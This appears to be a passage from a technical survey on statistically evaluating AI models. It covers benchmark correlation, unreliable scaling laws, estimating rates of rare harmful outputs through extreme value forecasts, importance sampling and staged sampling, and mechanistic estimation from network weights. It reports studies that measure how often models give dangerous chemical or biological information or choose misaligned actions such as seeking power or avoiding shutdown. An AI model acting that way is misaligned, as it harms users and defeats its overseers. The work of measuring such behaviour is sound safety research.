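With 12 benchmarks, a share of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. The share does not indicate why the benchmarks are correlated.

One possible reason is that many benchmarks test nearly the same thing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one version of each benchmark, since near-copies would have produced a dominant factor automatically. Similar content cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because their data include vision, safety and long documents as well as coding and mathematics. Of the 133 benchmarks, 131 correlated positively with the main factor even when the analysis included only scores that developers or evaluators had reported.

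But scores on very different benchmarks can be correlated even if models have no general ability. Suppose models have 12 separate skills, each of which improves when developers use more computation and better data. If these shared improvements account for 84% of the variance in each skill and the rest is independent, every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.84. One factor again explains 85% of the variance, even though improving one skill directly would not improve the others. The collection includes models with between 1 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, so differences in computation and data could be large.

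Correlations between finished models' scores cannot distinguish these explanations. Better evidence would come from experiments that train a model on one kind of task and measure the effect on others, or from comparisons between models that had the same amount of training. The distinction matters little for predicting the scores of the next ordinary model, but it matters a great deal for a model with unusual training, such as heavy training on mathematics. That model's high mathematics score is a sign of strength elsewhere if there is a general ability, but it may not be if the skills have merely improved together in the past.

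The evidence for one or two factors also has a weakness. Most model-benchmark pairs in the data have no score, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked the result on smaller tables with no gaps. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variance in each, but one table had only six models and another only seven. After subtracting the averages, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so it is not surprising that two factors explain most of the variance.

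### From smaller to larger models

Developers also use results from smaller models to predict how a large model will perform before they train it. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls reliably as developers increase model size, data and computation. The loss is an average over a very large number of predictions. Scores on particular tasks often change much less regularly.

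A common approach is to assume that a task score $y$ depends on the loss $x$ on held-out text through a curve such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b ,$$

where the analyst fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly improved after a long period of little change.

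The choice of held-out text can also change the conclusion. On one reading task, models trained on one collection of web text seemed better than models trained on another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and found that a test of common sense had an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in the other, although both used some of the same training data.

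The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models, and some of the irregular curves may reflect the measurements rather than the models. For example, a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it showed a trend in the other study, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make more tasks predictable, and advise developers to check each task for a regular trend before relying on one.

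As with test results, an average over tasks is smoother than the individual task scores if their irregularities are mostly independent. Suppose scores on each of 46 tasks deviate from a smooth curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard deviation of the average is 0.7 points if the deviations are independent, but 2.3 points if they have a correlation of 0.2.

Sudden improvements on individual tasks can also produce a smooth average, if they happen at different model sizes. If each of 100 tasks goes from 0% to 100% at a particular model size, and these sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 billion and 100 billion weights, the average rises by about 15 points each time the model doubles in size. If half of the tasks instead depend on the same new skill, they all improve at once and the average jumps by 50 points.

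Extending the curve to larger models also requires assuming that scores will keep improving at the same rate. In the example, scores would rise steadily to 50% for models with up to 10 billion weights, whether larger models' scores on the other 50 tasks rise gradually, all rise at 20 billion weights, or never rise. Testing the small models on more questions would not distinguish these cases, because every small model fails all 50 remaining tasks.

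## Rates of rare behaviour

The predictions in the last section used a model's scores on questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. But an evaluator estimating the rate of a rare failure may not have observed any failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users send far more inputs than any developer can test, so failures that never appeared during development are likely to become prominent in use.

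### No failures in n tests

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and an evaluator tests it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from the input distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

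If 1,000 tests show no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 tests raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%.

### Failures that come in clusters

The bound can be far too low if failures tend to occur together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies this problem for safety-critical software, such as that in nuclear plants and self-driving cars. A car may make several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change, and one failure may corrupt a program's internal state and cause more failures.

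They use a model with two unknowns: the overall failure rate $x$, and the probability $\lambda$ that a test fails if the previous one failed. Since a share $x$ of all tests must fail, the probability of a failure after a success is $x(1-\lambda)/(1-x)$. The chance of no failures in $n$ tests is therefore

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{x(1-\lambda)}{1-x}\right)^{n-1} .$$

If the tests are independent, $\lambda$ equals $x$ and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 2.9% on $x$, about the same as 100 independent tests. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, the bound is 22%. An evaluator cannot estimate $\lambda$ from a record with no failures, because $\lambda$ is the probability that a failure is followed by another.

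When testing a language model, the evaluator can avoid this dependence by drawing each input independently and starting a new conversation for each one. Results can still be dependent if the tests are made from a few templates or from consecutive steps of one agent's task.

### What a prior adds

The 95% bound does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below it. That statement needs a prior distribution for the rate. If $X$ is the unknown rate, the probability that it is at most $b$ after $n$ independent tests without a failure is

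$$P(X \le b \mid \text{no failures}) = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[(1-X)^n\, \mathbf{1}_{X \le b}\big]}{\mathrm{E}\big[(1-X)^n\big]} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{X \le b}$ is 1 if the rate is at most $b$ and 0 otherwise. A uniform prior gives almost the same 95% bound as before. An informative prior can give a lower bound, but then part of the conclusion comes from the prior.

Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any tests, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to know whether it fails at most once in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior assigns 90% probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and 10% to a rate just above one in 1,000. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence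 that the rate is at most one in 1,000 rises from 90% to 96%. With a uniform prior, it would be only 63% after the same tests.

A prior can also include doubts about whether tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds for an assessor who has a full prior for the failure rate but only partial beliefs about correlation. Salako and Zhao find that, with such doubts, a long record without failures will eventually reduce confidence in the system unless the assessor is confident enough at the start.

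For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, independently of the others. The remaining 1% is the probability that the system has an even chance of failing on its first use and then repeats that result forever. After one success, the assessor's confidence in the first possibility is 99.5%. After ten million successes it is 0.9%, because even a system that reliable would almost certainly have failed by then. A single failure among the successes would have ruled out the second possibility, so a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a perfect one, as Salako and Zhao also found.

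### A few inputs with most of the risk

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model produces a given behaviour in response to it. This is a question's success rate, with the behaviour counted as the success. Averaging it over the input distribution gives the overall rate of the behaviour.

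If $N$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and the model answers each once, the chance that none produces the behaviour is the product of the terms $1-p_i$. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1-p_i) \approx 1 - e^{-(p_1 + \dots + p_N)} ,$$

where the approximation holds if every $p_i$ is small. A million queries with a probability of one in a million each have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once, although no single query is dangerous. For queries drawn independently from the input distribution, the chance is $1-(1-\bar p)^N$, where $\bar p$ is the average elicitation probability.

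That average is hard to estimate when a few queries account for most of the risk. Suppose one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and the rest have probabilities near zero. The average is then about five in a million. An evaluator who tests 1,000 random queries has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous queries and estimating an average near zero. In the other 1% of cases, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. The estimate's standard error is ten times the true average, even if the evaluator measures every tested query's probability perfectly.

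Here the evaluator can know the elicitation probability of each of the 1,000 tested queries and still know almost nothing about the average, because the errors come from queries missing from the sample. In most of the earlier examples, an evaluator could estimate mean accuracy well while knowing little about any single question. If all queries had the same elicitation probability, measuring it on one query would be enough to know the average.

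Correlation between users' queries also affects the chance of any failure. In the example, 100,000 independently drawn queries would produce 0.5 failures on average, with a 39% chance of at least one. If all 100,000 users instead sent the same randomly chosen query, the average would still be 0.5, but there would be a one in 100,000 chance of any failure, in which case about half of the users would see one.

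### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

Jones and colleagues try to predict the most dangerous queries in deployment from a much smaller set of test queries. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each test query. Even if no output shows the behaviour, the model may assign it a small probability that can be calculated.
2. Convert each probability to a score $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. The score rises with the probability and spreads out very small values. For example, probabilities of 0.000001, 0.01 and 0.5 have scores of −2.6, −1.5 and 0.4.
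3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in $N$ exceeds, $\psi(N) = -(\log N + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

Under this line, $-\log p$ for the riskiest query in $N$ falls as a power of $N$. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. A tenfold increase in queries then lowers $-\log p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the forecast probability for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about 1.7%. If the second measured probability had been two in 10,000, the forecast would have been 3.9%.

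The reason for fitting only the highest scores comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares its main result to the central limit theorem. Under weak conditions, the part of a distribution above a high threshold $u$ approaches one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

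$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. Jones and colleagues' straight line is the case where $\xi$ approaches zero and the curve becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ were negative, the scores would have a maximum, and if it were positive, very high scores would be more common than the line implies. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training, so its main support has to come from experiments.

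### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments covered harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a key word in it, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. Other experiments measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions).

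The forecasts of the highest probability used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the result for 10,000 to 90,000, so the deployment set was 10 to 900 times larger. The forecasts of the chance of at least one occurrence used 1,000 queries to predict the result for up to 500,000. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it relies mainly on ordinary queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

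| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful information | Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information | Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information | Chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Share of system prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

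The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest probability of harmful information were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. For misaligned choices, the errors were larger when no test prompt had a probability above 0.5, at 0.19 powers of ten for the method and 0.28 for the baseline. These are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

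A smaller experiment used repeated sampling, which measures something closer to what a developer wants to know. The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where the highest probability was below 0.5 in testing but above 0.5 in deployment.

Average error in powers of ten is useful only if every estimate is above zero, since an estimate of zero has an infinite error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite even when an estimate is zero. The score can also penalise underestimates and overestimates differently, because an underestimate may hide a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditing effort.

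Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it, so they suggest building test sets from past usage. The test set must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to lie in the part of the distribution where the line fits. Only those ten scores determine the line, so the forecast depends heavily on which queries are sampled. Their deployment sets were also far smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives.

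### When the line points to the wrong place

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. The rare behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest scores was too low for all eleven language models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

The forecast error has three parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high, because the top score is on average rarer than the fit assumes. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. A rare kind of input missing from the test set makes the forecast too low.

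The most serious problem is a kind of query missing from the test set, because nothing in the test results reveals it. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind with an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, and its ten highest scores may still lie on a perfect straight line. A million deployed queries would include about 100 of that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum note that no forecaster can predict the scores of rare inputs if the scores of common inputs carry little information about them.

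They therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. The training can only correct for kinds of input that the original set contains.

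### Sampling from a distribution where failures are common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolating from near-failures. The evaluator draws outputs from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the rare event is common, and then gives each output a weight to correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the target model's probability of output $x$, $q(x)$ is the proposal's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

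$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, h(x) .$$

The last expression is the average of $h(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over outputs drawn from the proposal. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can.

For example, suppose a model has two harmful outputs, A with a probability of 0.00009 and B with 0.00001, so its failure rate is one in 10,000. The proposal produces A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time. Each A gets a weight of 0.00009/0.3 = 0.0003 and each B a weight of 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain about 300 of A and 200 of B, which gives

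$$\frac{300 \times 0.0003 + 200 \times 0.00005}{1000} = 0.0001 .$$

The standard error is about 4% of the failure rate. Sampling the target model directly would take about 5.7 million outputs to be as precise.

Now suppose there is also a harmful output C with a probability of four in 10,000 under the target but only one in a million under the proposal. The true failure rate is then five in 10,000. In 99.9% of evaluations with 1,000 samples, C does not appear, and the evaluator again gets an estimate of about one in 10,000 with an apparent error of 4%. In the remaining 0.1%, a single C raises the estimate to about 0.4. The estimate is correct on average over all possible evaluations, but almost every evaluation gives about a fifth of the true rate with a small apparent error.

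Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use an altered, less safe version of the target model as the proposal for importance sampling. They mix in some of the target's own probabilities to keep every output possible, though some may still be very rare. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests and compared the results with direct estimates from 10,000 answers per request. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would usually include no failures at that rate.

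The comparison is weaker for the rarest failures. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 answers contains no failures 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a direct estimate of zero, so the remaining direct estimates are too high on average. Some importance sampling estimates were far below one in a million, too low for direct sampling to check.

The 10,000 answers also show how misleading a single answer can be. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. In 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. It gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, and so looked safer, until there were about 1,000 answers per request, after which it gave harmful answers to more.

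Even an accurate estimate for one request may not apply to similar requests. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without changing its meaning or trying to get around safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each wording, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst rewordings.

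They also used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because the second set was only 2.3 times larger than the first and the random split would put different wordings of the same request in both.

The method needs access to the model's weights and uses a language model to detect harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that this check misses. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

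### Reaching a rare event in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a related method, RareTrap, that needs only a model's responses. It estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and finds the severity that 10% of the responses exceed. It then generates new prompts from that top 10%, keeps only those whose responses exceed that severity, and repeats the process until enough responses reach the target severity.

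They studied two behaviours that waste computing resources: responses of at least 20,000 tokens, and responses that repeat themselves almost entirely. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, 10% of responses were longer than 878 tokens, 10% of those were longer than 1,719, and 10% of those were longer than 8,118. Of the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore

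$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335 .$$

This took 3,700 responses. The same number of direct tests would produce only about 1.2 such failures on average, and the resulting estimate would have a standard error of about 90% of the true rate. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the staged estimate would have an error of about 17%. The actual error is probably larger, because the new prompts at each stage descend from only 100 earlier ones.

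RareTrap reached the target behaviour in all 40 experiments on ten open-weight models and in every experiment on two proprietary models. Its average estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared them. They do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much smaller probabilities, and they note that tied severity scores can bias the estimates.

The results also depend heavily on the input distribution. The prompts are random sequences of words whose frequencies come from a second language model, and changing that model changed some probabilities by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one source of prompts and 0.09% with another. Both figures may be accurate because they apply to different populations of inputs, but neither is an estimate of how often users would see the behaviour.

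The stages can miss a severe response if similar prompts all produce ordinary ones, because the early stages are likely to discard that whole group of prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single response. The method samples only from the original model, but gives more of the samples to unfinished responses whose internal signals suggest that a failure is likely. This removes the need for a separate proposal, but the gain in efficiency depends on how well the signals predict failures.

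### Errors that the data do not reveal

The zero-failure bound, the extreme value forecast and importance sampling each rely on something that the evaluator can't check from the results alone.

| Method | Main assumption | Error that its own data may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Tests are independent | Failures that come in clusters |
| Extreme value forecast | The line continues, and the test set contains the riskiest kinds of query | A bend beyond the highest test scores, or a missing kind of query |
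| Importance sampling | The proposal often produces the target's main kinds of failure | A kind of failure that the proposal rarely produces |

The zero-failure bound makes the weakest assumptions but needs the most tests. The other two methods need fewer because they add assumptions about the shape of the tail or the kinds of failure. All three give wrong results for deployment if users' inputs differ from the tested ones, or if the judge consistently misses a type of failure.

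An evaluator can combine the methods, for example by using importance sampling to estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then fitting a line to the highest probabilities. Angell and colleagues suggest this as an improvement on calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. But if the proposal distribution misses a kind of failure, the scores used to fit the line will also be too low.

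The zero-failure bound also applies to kinds of query that are missing from a test set. If 1,000 independently drawn queries include none of a particular kind, that kind could still make up 0.3% of the input distribution. If every query of that kind caused a failure, the overall failure rate would then be at least 0.3%, even if the tested queries all had very small, precisely measured probabilities of failure.

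## Computing an average from the weights instead of from samples

A network's weights determine its output on every possible input, including kinds of input that no test set contains. Together with a mathematically specified input distribution, they also determine the average output, which is a definite number, like the value of an integral. Because the weights are known, there is no uncertainty about fitted parameters and no identifiability problem. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since a network with 256 binary inputs has about $10^{77}$ possible inputs, too many to run.

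Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on a random selection of inputs. Mechanistic estimation instead works from the weights, usually by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of the numbers that pass through it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) develops such methods in the hope of estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests.

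### The first two layers

Most of this work concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. The activation function, which turns a unit's weighted total into its output, is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative total with zero.

Suppose the inputs are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total $Z$ in a first-layer unit is then also normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance $\sigma^2$ equal to the sum of the unit's squared weights. The mean after rectification is

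$$\mathrm{E}[\max(0,Z)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{z}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}\, dz = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\,\sigma .$$

For a unit with weights of 3 and 4, $\sigma$ is 5 and the mean output is 1.99. This calculation is exact and takes a few operations, whereas averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.03.

The second layer is harder because its inputs are correlated. Suppose two first-layer units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2)$, and a second-layer unit computes $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$. $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have a variance of $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, or 0.341. If they were independent, their difference would have a variance of 0.682, and treating that difference as normal in the formula above would give a mean output of 0.329.

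But both units depend on $x_1$, and their outputs have a covariance of 0.254. By the variance identity, the difference has a variance of only 0.173. The same formula then gives a mean of 0.166, compared with the exact mean of 0.126. The remaining error arises because the difference is not normally distributed. For example, it is exactly zero on the 40% of inputs where both first-layer totals are negative.

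### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this style of reasoning in general. A person estimating a complicated quantity treats its parts as uncorrelated until someone points out a reason for a correlation, then revises the estimate. Unlike a proof, such an argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion, and a further reason can overturn it.

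ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of the logical circuit "($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", where each $x$ is true half of the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming that the brackets are independent gives a probability of 1/16 for the circuit. But $x_2$ appears in both brackets, and the circuit is true exactly when all three variables are true, so the correct probability is 1/8.

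Many units in a network share inputs, so a mechanistic estimate needs a systematic way to record their correlations and pass them on to the next layer.

### Propagating cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe how a set of random variables varies together. The first-order cumulant $\kappa(X)$ is the mean, and the second-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance. Higher-order cumulants describe joint variation that the lower orders leave out. Their definition comes from splitting an average product into all possible groups. For three variables,

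$$\mathrm{E}[XYZ] = \kappa(X,Y,Z) + \kappa(X,Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X,Z)\kappa(Y) + \kappa(Y,Z)\kappa(X) + \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z) .$$

A normal distribution has no nonzero cumulants of third or higher order, so a few low-order cumulants can describe a distribution that is close to normal.

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced, starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them at every step of the network. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ is the easy step. If $Y_a = \sum_i W_{ai} X_i$, then

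$$\kappa(Y_a, Y_b, Y_c) = \sum_{i,j,k} W_{ai} W_{bj} W_{ck}\, \kappa(X_i, X_j, X_k) ,$$

and the other orders follow the same pattern. The second-order version is the earlier double sum for variances and covariances.

Wide networks are easier because each unit adds up many outputs, and if those outputs are independent, the total is nearly normal by the central limit theorem. For example, the output of a rectified unit with $\sigma = 1$ has a variance of 0.341 and a third cumulant of 0.326. If a unit in the next layer adds up 256 independent outputs of this kind, each with a weight of 1/16, the total has the same variance, but its third cumulant is only 0.02.

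The activation function requires an approximation. The algorithm replaces it with a sum of Hermite polynomials, chosen to minimise the average squared error under a normal distribution. For a total with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the first terms are

$$\max(0,z) \approx 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2-1) .$$

If two such totals are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, their rectified outputs have a covariance of

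$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \frac{\rho^4}{48\pi} + \dots$$

In a random network, the correlation $\rho$ between two different units is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of units in a layer (the width). When $n$ is 256, this is about 0.06, and the first two terms are accurate to within one part in 100,000. But for a unit's own variance, $\rho = 1$, and the same two terms are 3% too low at any width. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, by expanding the square of the activation function.

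When the totals are not normal, higher-order cumulants supply corrections. In the two-unit example, the difference $h_1 - h_2$ has a mean and third cumulant of zero, a standard deviation $s$ of 0.416 and a fourth cumulant $\kappa_4$ of 0.074. Including the fourth cumulant changes the estimated mean to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(1 - \frac{\kappa_4}{24\,s^4}\right) \approx 0.149 .$$

| What the calculation includes | Estimated mean output |
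|---|---|
| Variances only | 0.329 |
| Variances and covariance | 0.166 |
| Variances, covariance and fourth cumulant | 0.149 |
| Exact value | 0.126 |

### Wide networks with random weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in untrained MLPs. Each layer has $n$ units, the weights are independent normal variables with variance $2/n$, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The algorithm estimates each network's average output from that network's weights, and Wu and colleagues average the squared error of these estimates over many random networks.

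Running one input through a layer takes about $n^2$ operations. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs for a typical error of $\varepsilon$, so it takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The paper's first theorem states that cumulant propagation can match this. The second states that storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to order $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ faster.

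Both theorems cover networks with a fixed number of layers as the width grows. They require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a permitted error that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The second also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be no larger than order $1/n^2$. Wu and colleagues believe the results extend to general activation functions, and they used ReLU in most of their experiments.

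For a network of width $n$, an algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order $K$ has a squared error of order $1/n^K$. Tracking only means and covariances ($K=2$) takes about $n^3$ operations per layer, as many as running $n$ inputs. At a width of 256, averaging over 256 sampled inputs gives a squared error of 1/256 of the output's variance. The squared error of cumulant propagation is proportional to $1/256^2$, or 1/65,536, but the constant depends on the depth and may be large.

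Wu and colleagues measured the actual errors in networks of up to 256 units per layer, using 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. At width 256 and with the same number of operations, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100, in some cases more, with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

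These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

When Wu and colleagues removed the separate treatment of variances and a related adjustment from the approximation, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. Tracking more cumulants can also make the estimate worse in narrow networks, where the higher-order terms are not small.

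### Deeper networks and the 2026 contest

Each layer's approximation errors feed into the next, so the advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the fourth-order algorithm did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 8 for a third-order algorithm and by 16 for a fourth-order one.

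In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to find better methods. Contestants write a program that estimates the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of operations, using any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in the first main phase tended to be variations of sampling. That phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduces $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowers the conjectured limit for a third-order algorithm by a factor of 512. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

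In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the contestant skye_nygaard (2026) replaced random inputs with the same fixed, evenly spread set for every network. The method's score, which combines error and computation, was 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling's.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's unofficial survey written with help from a language model, gives more detail on why cumulant methods fell behind. One team cut the third-order algorithm's squared error after 32 layers by 77%, but the error was still about eight times that of a method using a fixed set of inputs. This implies that the original algorithm's error was about 35 times that of the fixed-input method. In the team's tests, squared error grew as depth to the power 2.69 for the third-order algorithm and 4.13 for the fourth-order one, close to the conjectured exponents of 3 and 4.

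The survey also reports that estimates based on means and covariances have a minimum error that a bigger budget does not reduce. Sampling error keeps falling as the budget grows, so sampling eventually becomes more accurate than any fixed approximation. The same team also combined the two approaches by using cumulants from the ninth layer to correct a sampling estimate, just as predicted scores can correct for an unrepresentative sample of questions. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%).

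The contest results do not contradict the theorems, which concern networks of fixed depth as the width grows. However, the results show that the advantage at four layers is a poor predictor of the advantage at 32 layers.

### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues also estimated small probabilities by replacing the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if the total is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3. The networks again had 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, and the third-order algorithm used about as many operations as running a network on 5,695 inputs.

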